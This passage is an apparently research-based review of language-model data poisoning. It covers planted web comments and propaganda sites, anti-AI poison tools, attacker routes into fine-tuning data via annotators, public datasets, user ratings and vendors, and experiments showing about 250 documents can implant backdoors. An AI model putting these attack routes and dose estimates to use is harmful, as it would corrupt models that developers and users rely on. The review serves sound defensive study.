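| Repeated text after a trigger, to make the model reveal its instructions | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger, to make the model answer harmful requests | Trigger 6.7%, content of the answers 70.0% |
| A claim that one company or product is better than another | 65.3% |

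Rewriting seems to work well against backdoors, which are useless without their trigger, but poorly against slanted claims, about two thirds of which survived. A model trained on the rewritten pages containing harmful answers would probably not learn the backdoor, but it might become somewhat more willing to answer harmful requests in general. These results come from one rewriting model and one instruction.

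### How far to trust the 0.13%

To avoid harming anyone, Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites. They used only their own local copies of WordPress to check that comments could be posted and then extracted. Saved pages don't show how many comments a site's spam filter or moderator would have blocked, and the team replaced existing comments, so the planted text always took the place of something a site had already accepted. The saved pages also came from a past crawl, so the estimate assumes that a later crawl returns to the same page while the comment is still there. Each of these limitations makes the 0.13% estimate more likely to be too high than too low, at least for an attacker who doesn't select pages.

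The true figure could also be higher or lower because the estimate covers only one open pipeline, and nobody outside the large AI companies knows what their crawlers collect or how they filter it. Survival rates vary widely between pipelines. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran one batch of deliberately faulty text through the published filters of three well-known web corpora. DCLM's filters kept 0.1% of it, FineWeb's kept 13.0% and C4's kept 50.8%.

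### Activists' poison in Common Crawl

That faulty text came from Poison Fountain, one of several tools that opponents of AI have released. According to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, they aim to feed future systems enough bad material to make them less useful. Website owners who install Poison Fountain forward crawlers' requests to a service that returns plausible but faulty documents and code. Nepenthes and Iocaine, the other two tools that Zhang and colleagues studied, are tarpits, which send a crawler through an endless maze of generated pages. They are mainly meant to waste the crawler's time, and any damage to training data is a side effect.

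Zhang and colleagues looked for the output of such tools in Common Crawl's collections from January to June 2026. They started from eight addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit and found 564 distinct generated documents from three of them. Of these, 495 came from a Nepenthes maze, 55 from a tarpit that a blogger had built, and 14 from Poison Fountain. The tools' developers ran all three sites. The one independent Poison Fountain installation among the eight did not appear in Common Crawl. The team found another 4,353 documents on two sites belonging to Iocaine's developer, which they counted separately because nobody had disclosed those sites on Reddit.

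Filters removed this material because of its form. Most of the Poison Fountain text that failed broke a rule requiring most words to contain a letter, and real technical documentation broke that rule even more often. When the team rebuilt the blogger's tarpit, 91.9% of its pages passed FineWeb's filters, but only 16.4% passed after the team removed the punctuation at the ends of paragraphs. The filters of StarCoder2, a project for training models on code, passed 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary GitHub files. Poison Fountain's code would reach those filters only if someone uploaded it to a public repository, because StarCoder2 doesn't take code from web pages.

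FineWeb is public, so Zhang and colleagues could check whether any of the tools' output had reached a finished corpus. They searched two of its crawls, which together contain more than 443 million documents, for the 36 Nepenthes pages that Common Crawl had captured in them, and found one. This is good evidence that generated junk can get from a website into a released dataset, but that very little of it does. The team didn't train a model on any of the tools' output, but a single page of nonsense among hundreds of millions is very unlikely to have changed one. Three annotators also checked 322 of Poison Fountain's documents by hand and found a factual or logical error in 68% of them and none in the rest.

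### The Pravda network and live search

Russian propagandists have far more resources than the activists. The Pravda network is a group of websites that republishes pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages, at a rate of over three million articles a year. Researchers at the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, accuse it of "LLM grooming", which means publishing in bulk to influence what language models say. In their article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, they are more cautious than the title and write of a "potential intent". They inferred the intent mostly from the design of the sites. The pages were so unfriendly to human visitors that people did not seem to be the intended audience, according to the American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?*

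Evidence of intent is more direct for a different Russian operation. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026), a Bloomberg report, describes 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under US, UK and EU sanctions. One planning document mentions 200,000 web pages for a German project and sets a target of "training" six AI platforms a month with edited articles. It isn't clear whether the planners meant getting text into training data or getting chatbots to cite it, and the target doesn't show that they achieved either.

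Many chatbots search the web before they answer. A chatbot that finds a Pravda article this way can repeat its claims even if no Pravda text was in its training data, and the effect ends when the developer blocks the site. Press reports have often confused this with contaminated training data. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's claims in 33% of answers. Meduza covered the report under the headline *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), but the NewsGuard passage it quoted was about the chatbots' "retrieved data".

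Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. In April 2025 they put 13 questions of their own to four chatbots, repeating each one to get 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 8%, nearly all from Microsoft's Copilot, and the chatbot used the link to support the claim in just four answers. The links came up mostly for very specific questions that few reputable outlets had covered. The researchers concluded that chatbots cite Pravda because of these gaps in coverage, which they call data voids, and that there is little evidence of grooming.

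They make a good case that the problem was rare in these chatbots. Their explanation of its cause is less convincing, because a propagandist who wants chatbots to cite him would do well to write about topics nobody else covers, and they acknowledge that someone may create a data void on purpose. A link shows only that a search found the page, not whether the model was trained on it.

Later audits have the same limitation. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that chatbots cited the Pravda network in 2 of 30 queries by the German broadcaster NDR, although the network's German site had published over 800,000 articles. The British think tank Demos studied a different Russian outlet and found that about one in six of 3,000 answers from five models supported or amplified the outlet's claims, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження*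 (2026). Demos emphasized false material that propagandists place on credible-looking sites for chatbots to find when they search.

### Evidence of an effect through training

Finding out whether propaganda has reached models through training requires examining the training data or testing a model without its search tool. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), does some of both. In November 2024 Common Crawl held 37 pages from the English Pravda site, and a year later about 40,000. The site makes crawling easy by publishing a directory of its pages for crawlers.

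The lab then gave a base model, Llama 3.1 405B, the opening sentence of various articles to see if it would continue them from memory. The model reproduced one 2023 article almost word for word. The article came from the Russian state broadcaster RT, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times that year. The model could not reproduce articles from Reliable Russian News, a site from the Russian operation Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. Common Crawl missed the articles of a pro-Chinese network called Glassbridge for the same reason it missed the advertisements. The articles load through JavaScript, so Common Crawl had saved empty pages.

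DFRLab could not run the memory test on Pravda, because the model's training data ends in December 2023 and most of the network's articles are newer. It nevertheless says that training data "has already been compromised". That fairly describes what it found for RT, but for Pravda it has shown only that the text is in the raw archive, before any developer's filters. The memory test can also miss sites that are in the training data, because models mostly memorise text they have seen many times. And a model that can recite an article won't necessarily repeat its claims when someone asks about the subject.

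The best evidence that propaganda changes a model through training concerns ordinary state media, which governments publish for human readers. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues found that 3.1 million Chinese documents in the public corpus CulturaX, or 1.64% of the Chinese total, overlapped with media that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They then gave Llama 2 13B additional pretraining on such material. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to political questions in Chinese were, nearly 80% of the time, more favourable to the government than the original model's. But the model saw those documents in concentrated form after its pretraining had finished, and the same 6,400 scattered through a corpus of billions could have much less effect.

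Smaller languages are probably more exposed because they have less other text to dilute the propaganda. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media makes up as much as 17.8% of FineWeb's Uyghur data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filters that its developers built to remove Russian state propaganda from their training data, partly because of the Pravda network. They believe nobody had done this before.

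Nobody has yet demonstrated that text planted to influence models has affected one through training. This includes text from the Pravda network, the Social Design Agency's pages and Poison Fountain. The lack of evidence is weak reassurance about Pravda, because a proper test requires a large base model with recent training data, and developers release few of those.

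## Who can reach fine-tuning data

Anyone can post text on the web and hope that a crawler collects it for pretraining. For fine-tuning, developers instead hire people to write examples, download published datasets, save users' conversations and ratings, and buy data from specialist companies. An attacker therefore has to tamper with what one of these suppliers delivers or become a supplier, which in some cases almost anyone can do.

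### Outside attackers and dishonest customers

Some AI companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model by uploading their own examples. A customer can deliberately use such a service to make the model misbehave, such as by training it to answer harmful requests. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) calls this data poisoning. It also uses the term for a company that accidentally trains on slanted news articles, and for an attacker who plants harmful text where a developer will collect it. Only the last case is data poisoning in the strict sense, because an attacker corrupts data that a developer trains on in good faith.

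The two cases have different victims and defenders. A customer who fine-tunes a model maliciously wants the bad behaviour and has to hide it from the company that hosts the model. Bowen and colleagues acted as such a customer by mixing up to 100 harmful examples into sets of 5,000. OpenAI's moderation system disabled the resulting versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. It did not evaluate the fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which learned to give moderately harmful answers. By contrast, a company whose data someone else has poisoned would want to remove the bad examples if it could find them.

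Experiments of this kind show how readily a model learns from bad examples, but not whether an outsider could get those examples into someone else's dataset. In their survey, Li and colleagues list injecting samples into training data and using a fine-tuning service as different kinds of access. They describe injection as the most common assumption in current research. Researchers usually add the poisoned examples themselves, so they do not test whether an attacker could.

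### Contracted annotators

Developers pay annotators to write prompts and answers or to choose the better of two answers, so a dishonest annotator could plant a complete example or reverse a preference label. Many annotators work through platforms such as Outlier, part of the data company Scale AI, whose customers have included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. To open an account, a worker provides a name, an address, a phone number, identity documents and tax details, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an investigation of the trade in these accounts.

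AlgorithmWatch found people on Facebook and WhatsApp selling accounts that had supposedly passed these checks. The buyers are mostly workers in low-wage countries who want European or American rates. One trader began opening an Outlier account using the phone number of a reporter posing as a Spanish resident. The reporter stopped only when Outlier asked for a photo ID. The trader said he obtained ten accounts a day this way. But when the reporter tried to buy a finished account, he paid $100 and received nothing. Another contact complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. The market seems to be real but full of fraud, and AlgorithmWatch never did any work on a false account.

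An attacker might not need a false identity, because these platforms recruit in large numbers around the world and an identity check doesn't reveal what a worker intends. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it verifies every contributor and monitors behaviour for signs of fraud, but it did not say directly whether it can be certain that the person who signed up is the one doing the work.

Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises an Inc. magazine investigation into a Scale AI programme that produced training data for Google in 2023 and 2024. According to internal documents and former contractors, people submitted gibberish, false information and text generated by ChatGPT, and many of them got paid because there were too few reviewers to catch them. A former manager said there were no background checks. Scale AI called the story inaccurate and said it had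 removed spam before sending data to customers.

The spammers wanted money and didn't care what Google's models learned. Still, a reviewer who misses gibberish would probably also miss a fluent answer with a deliberate flaw. Scale's reply, even if correct, is only partly reassuring, because a careful attacker would write examples that don't look like spam. Outlier may have become stricter since then. One of its workers told AlgorithmWatch that it had started banning significantly more people.

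### Public instruction datasets

Developers who can't afford many annotators often download datasets from hosting sites such as Hugging Face, where anyone can open an account and upload files. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026), a paper on detecting personal information in text, describes training data from 77 sources. Some belong to well-known organisations, including Anthropic and Google, and others to individual accounts, including one named NobodyExistsOnTheInternet. There is no sign that any of the 77 is poisoned, but a team that combines so many sources can hardly know who wrote each example.

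An attacker could publish a useful dataset with some bad examples in it, or add them to a collection that somebody else maintains. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) points out that the maintainers of Super-NaturalInstructions, a large public collection of tasks, encouraged anyone to submit to it. The paper also mentions FLAN-PaLM, a model whose developers combined more than a thousand open datasets. When developers merge collections, a poisoned example can reach people who have never heard of the dataset it came from.

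Maintainers can inspect submissions, but inspection works best against examples that are plainly wrong. Wan and colleagues distinguish dirty-label poison, in which the attacker can attach any answer to a prompt, from clean-label poison, in which every answer is correct. In a clean-label attack, the attacker selects examples that together teach the model a false association, such as treating any text that mentions a certain name as positive. Someone checking the examples one at a time would find no errors. Replacing all the answers wouldn't stop the attack either, because the new answers would be the same.

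Attackers can also use language models to polish poisoned answers cheaply before submitting them. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for attacks that insert a chosen name into a model's answers, used one model to write the poisoned examples and another to score how naturally the name fitted. It kept the best of up to three attempts at each example, at negligible cost compared with training. Because a model did the scoring, this doesn't establish how often the examples would fool a human reviewer, but it does make awkward writing an unreliable sign of poisoning.

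Data from a reputable publisher can also contain unsafe examples. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) found that some of the answers marked as preferred in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of human preferences, were unsafe, and they had to filter these out with a safety classifier. Nobody suggests an attacker put them there. HH-RLHF is also one of the 77 sources in the paper on personal information.

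### Contributed conversations

Some fine-tuning data comes from volunteers. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, describe two ways of collecting it, which give an attacker different amounts of control. In direct submission, people hand over finished conversations or examples. For example, the chatbot Vicuna's developers used conversations that people had shared through the site ShareGPT, and the LIMA dataset includes questions and answers from the public forum Stack Exchange. Direct contributors can write both the prompt and the answer.

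In the hosted setting, a provider runs a chatbot and keeps some of the conversations for training. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M were collected this way. Contributors write only the prompts, and the chatbot writes the answers. Some developers reduce contributors' control further by having other models write new answers to the prompts, as the Olmo 3 team did for most of its examples.

Neither setting requires the attacker to be an employee or to know which model the developer will train. Furukawa and Oprea's attacker knows only the subject, such as mathematics, and wants the finished model to reveal questions that other contributors submitted. When they added 50 poisoned examples to a fine-tuning set of about 5,000, a 14-billion-parameter model could be made to reproduce 8.84% of other people's questions almost word for word, up from 2.38%. The best automatic filter they tried missed most of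 the poisoned examples.

The poisoned exchanges were ordinary questions and requests for questions, so they were hard to spot. But the researchers inserted them into existing mathematics and coding datasets rather than submitting them to a service that was collecting conversations. A real provider might discard most of what it receives, in which case an attacker would have to submit many more examples than ended up in training.

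### User ratings

Ordinary chatbot users can often rate a response as good or bad, and some developers use these ratings for preference training. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker who can do only what these users can. The attacker chooses the prompt and the rating, but the model writes every response. The attacker can work around this by choosing prompts that sometimes lead the model to produce a false statement, and rating the response highly when it does.

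A few hundred such interactions made a 7-billion-parameter model repeat invented facts and write insecure code. The only check on the text would have been whatever filtering the developer applies to ratings. The test favors the attacker, though, because 10% of the 2,000 training examples in the experiments with invented animals were poisoned, and a popular service would collect far more honest ratings than that. Hillel and colleagues reply that the number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share, citing the study by Souly and colleagues. Even so, a provider could limit how many ratings it accepts from one account, which would force the attacker to create many accounts.

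### Data vendors

Scale AI, Surge and Mercor manage thousands of contractors and deliver their work to AI developers. An employee of such a vendor, or someone who broke into its systems, could in principle alter examples after the contractors finished them. The developer would then have to rely on its own checks to catch the changes. One vendor may also supply several developers, so a single intrusion could affect all of them.

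The data vendor Scale AI managed work for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, which relays a Business Insider investigation. The 85 documents that Business Insider reviewed contained instructions, project materials and training data. Anyone with the link could also edit some of these files, which is a more serious poisoning risk than a leak. A stranger might have changed the guidance that annotators followed, though TechRepublic does not report that anyone did.

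beSpacific's *Here's the list of websites gig workers used*, again citing Business Insider, reports that Surge also left files from its work for Anthropic open to anyone with the link. One file listed the websites annotators were allowed to use. An attacker with this list would know which outside pages could influence the fine-tuning data, although sites such as the Mayo Clinic's would not be easy to alter. Surge closed the files after Business Insider asked about them.

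### Two different victims

Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning data is easier to reach than pretraining data. Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, call fine-tuning the "arguably more accessible" target. Zhang, Rando and colleagues think attacks on post-training are "arguably less practical", because companies often check their private datasets by hand, whereas nobody can check a whole pretraining corpus. Graf and colleagues similarly describe web-scale datasets as the hardest to vet.

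Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about who the victim is. Karlsen and Eilertsen consider a small security team that adapts an open model or downloads a version somebody else has adapted. Zhang, Rando and colleagues consider a company that trains its own chatbot and keeps the post-training data private. An outsider can publish a dataset for the security team to find, but would have to get hired, break in or influence user feedback to reach the company's private data.

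These remarks overstate what either paper shows about access. Karlsen and Eilertsen worry about fine-tuning mainly because it takes fewer examples to change a model, which is a separate matter from who can supply those examples. In their scenario, the attacker also fine-tunes the model himself and offers it for download, so the team receives untrusted weights, but nobody has tampered with the team's own training data. The team that combined 77 public sources is a better example of one with an exposed dataset.

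Zhang, Rando and colleagues are probably right that a large laboratory examines its fine-tuning data more closely than its web data. But the problems reported at Scale AI are a reason to doubt that manual checking always works, and an attacker can also reach the data through user ratings, without being hired. A company that adapts an open model may write every fine-tuning example in-house and still inherit the effects of poisoned data from the original developer.

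### Breaches without known poisoning

None of this research or press coverage documents a case in which an outsider deliberately poisoned a developer's fine-tuning or preference data. The closest case is a 2026 breach at Mercor through LiteLLM, software that Mercor relied on. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* reports that the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken more than four terabytes of data, but that Mercor had not confirmed this. In coverage republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a Meta spokesman confirmed that the company had paused its work with Mercor. OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether its training data had been exposed.

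The laboratories were concerned about theft. The Next Web (2026) reports that the intruders may have obtained details of how several companies select and label their data, which competitors would find valuable. These accounts don't mention altered examples. Someone who can copy a vendor's files can't necessarily change them, but the breach shows that an attacker can break into a company that handles training data for several laboratories.

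The lack of a known case is hard to interpret, because a company might not notice a poisoned example, or might notice and prefer to keep quiet. Souly and colleagues observe that fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, but that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of poisoning web data. Researchers have rough estimates of how much planted text gets through on Wikipedia and in web comments. To make a similar estimate for contracted data, they would need a vendor's permission to submit harmless test examples and count how many pass review.

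## How many poisoned documents pretraining takes

Before Souly and colleagues' study, researchers who poisoned pretraining data generally fixed the attacker's share of the corpus. Zhang, Rando and colleagues, for example, set it at 0.1%. They trained models of every size on the same number of tokens, so the number of poisoned documents was also the same for every model, and the effect of that number couldn't be separated from the effect of the share.

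At that rate, an attack on a large model takes a lot of text. An attacker would need about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used to supply 0.1% of the 260 billion tokens that are Chinchilla-optimal for 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues mention an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.27% of Dolma, an earlier corpus from the Olmo team, through Wikipedia alone. That estimate holds only if Wikipedia supplies about 4% of the corpus and the attacker gets bad edits into 6.5% of Wikipedia. Wikipedia and Wikibooks supply 0.04% of the tokens in the Olmo 3 corpus, so the same edits would poison 0.0026% of it, well short of 0.1%.

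### The 72 models

Souly and colleagues kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while the models and their corpora grew. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on a Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, for eight combinations of model and corpus size. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents in separate runs, placing the documents at random positions and using three random seeds per setting, for a total of 72 models.

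The backdoor made the model produce gibberish, and Zhang, Rando and colleagues had used it before. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, then had the trigger, then randomly chosen tokens. The researchers picked this behaviour partly because they could measure it in a base model. They couldn't measure a backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests, because a base model hasn't yet learned to refuse them.

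To test for the backdoor, the team took 300 openings from texts outside the training data and had each model continue them, with and without the trigger at the end. They then compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

If every token had a probability of 1/200, the perplexity would be 200.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500 it worked at every model size. By the end of training, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, and the team judged text to be visibly degraded at an increase of 50. The table compares 250 documents, which averaged 1,680 tokens each, with what a 0.1% attack would need at the Chinchilla-optimal ratio.

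| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens that 250 documents make up | Documents needed for 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

The largest model's training data contained about one poisoned document per billion tokens, and the smallest model's about one per 48 million, yet both learned the backdoor. They also learned it at a similar point in training. Halfway through a run with 500 poisoned documents, every model had seen about 250 of them, but the 13-billion-parameter model had trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter one. The backdoor learning curves for different model sizes nearly coincided, more closely with 500 poisoned documents than with 250.

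An average rise in perplexity doesn't show how many of the 300 continuations turned into gibberish, because a few very improbable ones could raise the average. This makes the results hard to compare with an attack success rate. It matters less when comparing model sizes, which all use the same measure.

### How much the required number could vary

The team tested only three doses, so the number of poisoned documents needed may vary more than "near-constant" suggests. The threshold was between 100 and 250 documents for every combination of model and corpus, but it could have been 110 for the smallest corpus and 240 for the largest.

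Suppose the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs grows as some power k of the corpus size. Then k would be 1 if the attacker needed a fixed fraction of the corpus, and 0 if they needed a fixed number of documents. The corpora in the study ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, a factor of 43. Over that range, the number of documents needed could have risen by a factor of at most 2.5, so k is at most ln 2.5 / ln 43, or about 0.24.

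That limit is loose, but it is enough to rule out the old assumption. Even with k at 0.24, an attacker would need only about 535 documents for a corpus as large as Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion tokens. This estimate extrapolates well beyond the data and assumes that the model grows with its corpus, as it did in the experiment. Still, the difference between 250 and 535 documents would hardly matter to an attacker, while a 0.1% attack on the same corpus would take about 3.5 million documents.

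The growth of the models complicates the comparison because larger models tend to learn more from each example. More clean text could weaken the poison while the larger model makes up for it. The runs with half and double the usual text address this by varying the amount of clean text fourfold at a fixed model size. Success looked similar across these runs, but a fourfold range is narrow, and the same calculation for them alone allows a k of up to 0.66. The team's second set of experiments provides better evidence at a fixed model size.

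### Switching language in Pythia

The developers of Pythia, a family of open models, published the finished models, copies saved during training (called checkpoints), and the internal state of the training algorithm. This let Souly and colleagues resume the original training of the 6.9-billion-parameter model partway through and add poison, which took far less computation than starting again. This time they planted the backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German.

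Each poisoned sequence was an English text in which the 300 tokens after the trigger had been replaced with their German translation. Switching languages is a more demanding test than producing gibberish, which only requires the model's predictions to collapse. The model has to keep writing sensible text in another language. The switch is also easy to score, because a continuation is either in German or not.

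In one group of runs, the team resumed training at the halfway point for 300 steps, each a single parameter update on a batch of 1,024 sequences. The poison rate ranged from 0.1% to 5% of sequences. The model takes about 300 steps to train on 300 poisoned sequences at the lowest rate, but only about six at the highest. When the team plotted the attack's success against the number of poisoned sequences seen so far, the runs fell on roughly the same curve, so the fiftyfold difference in rate mattered little once the count was the same. Every run used the same model, so model size can't explain this result.

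The team also varied the share of each poisoned batch that was poisonous (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often they inserted such a batch (every step, every second step or every fifth step). The frequency hardly mattered, but when the share was higher, the model needed to see more poisoned sequences before the attack worked.

Souly and colleagues hypothesize that a model needs a certain number of successive updates that include poison. A hundred poisoned sequences affect a hundred updates if each is in a different batch, but only one if they are all in the same batch. If the hypothesis is right, an attacker whose pages are scattered through a corpus, as they normally would be, gets close to the best result from each page without having to arrange them.

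The number of updates can't be the whole explanation, though. In another experiment, the team trained on batches made up entirely of poisoned sequences, and four such batches, containing 4,096 sequences in total, were enough for a high success rate. In the gibberish experiment, 100 documents were not enough, even though they probably affected nearly 100 separate updates. The two experiments used different backdoors and different measures, but the number of updates and the strength of each one probably both matter. The number of documents needed therefore depends on the behaviour and on how the poison is spread, and isn't always 250.

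The experiment with fully poisoned batches was mainly a test of whether the poison's timing matters. The team gave the same poison to checkpoints from steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of the original 143,000. The last checkpoint had been trained on about four times as much clean text as the first. Because Pythia's developers had lowered the learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each update) during the original training, the team used the same rate for all three checkpoints. All three learned the backdoor after about four batches. With the original learning rates, it took roughly the same number of batches, though the results from the earliest checkpoint were noisier.

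A search program that looks for simple formulas fitted the success rate in these runs as

success rate = 0.0047^(0.37^β)

where β measures the amount of poison. The paper defines β as the number of poisoned samples, but the formula fits the reported results only if β counts whole poisoned batches. It then gives about 14% after one batch, 48% after two, 76% after three and 90% after four. The amount of clean text doesn't appear in it. The researchers warn that many other formulas would fit equally well and that the choice depends on which mathematical operations the program may use. With three checkpoints to go on, the formula is a convenient description of the data and not much more.

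The poisoning did no obvious damage to the model's other abilities. The model still wrote English when the trigger was absent, and after five poisoned batches and 995 clean ones, its scores on seven standard tests were within one percentage point of the original model's. It sometimes switched to German after a string that only resembled the trigger, but this nearly stopped after it had trained on clean text for a while.

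### Why extra clean text might not help

Adding clean text may not weaken the effect of poison the way people usually assume, because clean text doesn't necessarily contradict what the poison teaches. If a trigger never occurs in ordinary documents, none of them shows the model what should normally follow it. More clean text then makes the poison a smaller share of the data without adding counterexamples. This is conjecture, but it fits the results for both backdoors.

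Clean text could still erase the backdoor indirectly, since each update changes parameters that the backdoor also relies on. A toy calculation shows when this would matter. Suppose that each poisoned document strengthens the association by an amount g, and that each clean update afterwards removes a small fraction λ of whatever strength there is. If n poisoned documents arrive with T clean updates between them, the strength just after the last one is

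g(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r), where r = (1 − λ)ᵀ

When the model forgets very little over all of training, r is close to 1 and the strength is about n × g, so only the count matters. When it forgets a lot over all of training but little between consecutive poisoned documents, the strength is about g/(λT). Doubling the gap between poisoned documents then halves the strength, so the rate is what mainly matters.

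On this account, the number of poisoned documents needed would stay constant as long as forgetting is slow compared with the length of training, but this could break down in a longer run. In the Pythia experiments, clean training weakened the backdoor only gradually, which is consistent with slow forgetting. Real training is much more complicated, because the learning rate changes over time and g surely depends on what the model has already learned.

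Souly and colleagues suggest another possible reason for the constant count, which is that larger models tend to learn from fewer examples. Bowen and colleagues had already concluded that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning. If additional clean text dilutes the poison a little and greater size makes the model a little more susceptible, the two effects could roughly cancel. The constant count would then be partly a coincidence of the Chinchilla-optimal ratio, under which model size and data grow together. A developer who trained a small model on far more text would get the dilution without the extra susceptibility. The Pythia runs suggest that dilution is weak, but the 300-step runs were too short to show how it adds up over trillions of tokens.

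Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, looked for a mechanism in a classifier that separates two clouds of points and is simple enough to solve exactly. The attacker shifts a fraction π of the points in one class by a distance α in a fixed direction, which serves as the trigger, and gives them the other class's label. If the classifier can only draw a straight boundary, α has to grow as π^(−1/2) for the attack to keep working as the poison becomes rarer.

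They then gave the classifier one more term, which squares a point's position along a single direction, and aligned that direction with the trigger. This models a network that learns features from the data instead of using fixed ones. The poison turns the new term into a trigger detector, whose effect on the decision grows as πα⁴, compared with πα² for the straight boundary. As π shrinks, the trigger's strength α now needs to grow only as π^(−1/4). With a hundredth of the poison, the trigger must be ten times as strong for the straight boundary but only about three times as strong for the detector.

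Seddik and Seddik overstate this result when they call it the theoretical counterpart of the constant count in language models. The poisoned fraction π still matters in their theory, because a trigger of fixed strength loses its effect as π falls. But the gibberish experiments used the same trigger for every corpus. The theory also assumes unlimited data, so it has a poison rate but no poison count. Their tests used synthetic points and small images with at least 1% of one class poisoned, thousands of times the share in the language models' training data. Still, the result gives a reason to expect dilution to protect a neural network less than analyses of simpler classifiers suggest.

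### Damage that does depend on the rate

Some poisoning works without a trigger. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a share ε of the pretraining tokens and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. They defined the damage Δ as the relative increase in perplexity over a model of the same design trained for the same time on clean data. The results fitted a power law, Δ ≈ Cεᵃ, so the damage shrank as the share of corrupted tokens fell.

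They were mainly interested in the exponent a, which was not a whole number. A simple argument gives a value of 2. Adding a small share ε of poison moves the best parameters by an amount proportional to ε. The clean loss is flat at the old optimum, like the bottom of a bowl, so a small step away raises it in proportion to the square of the step. Halving the poisoning rate should then cut the damage to a quarter.

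Halder and colleagues got a different exponent only for data in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. Limiting the influence of extreme examples can protect a learner from poisoned ones, but it also discards some of the information in genuine ones. They solved a model of this trade-off in which a number q sets how quickly examples become rarer as they get more extreme. The exponent is q/(q + 2) if the amount of data stays in proportion to the number of quantities the model has to learn, and 2 − 2/q if data is plentiful. For q = 4, these are about 0.67 and 1.5. It is uncertain whether real pretraining resembles either case, and they present the link to language models as a hypothesis.

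With any of these exponents, a fixed number of bad documents does less general damage as the corpus grows, which is the opposite of what happened with the gibberish backdoor. Competition from clean text could explain the difference. Corrupted text with no trigger trains the model toward the wrong continuation in ordinary contexts, where billions of clean documents train it toward the right one. The constant C and the exponent also changed with model size and during training, so no single curve gives the harm done by a given rate.

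The figure of 250 documents applies to backdoors, so anyone who wants to make a model generally worse, as the makers of Poison Fountain do, has little reason to be encouraged by it.

### The claim about models of any size

The experiments covered models with up to 13 billion parameters, so they don't show that a small number of documents can poison a model of any size. Anthropic, which took part in the research, nevertheless titled its announcement "A small number of samples can poison LLMs of any size". Souly and colleagues used similar words on the website of an Oxford research group, and according to TechRadar's *How many malicious docs does it take to poison an LLM?*, this amount of corrupted data can disrupt models "regardless of their size". In the post itself, Anthropic limits the finding to this setup and to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. Birchtree's *LLMs can be poisoned*,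 a blog post responding to people who shared only the headline, quotes a further caveat from Anthropic that nobody knows how far the trend will hold as models grow.

One gap is size, since Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, has 31 times as many parameters as the largest model in the study. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which examines how hidden weaknesses in AI agents could combine, adds that the most advanced models are often mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their parameters. Souly and colleagues trained only dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. It isn't obvious which way this difference in architecture would change the result.

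The ratio of training text to parameters is another gap. No model in the main experiment trained on more than about 40 tokens per parameter, whereas the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 trained on nearly 850. If forgetting does build up over a long run, it would show at ratios like Olmo 3's. The gap has some practical importance because many people download and run small models with very long training.

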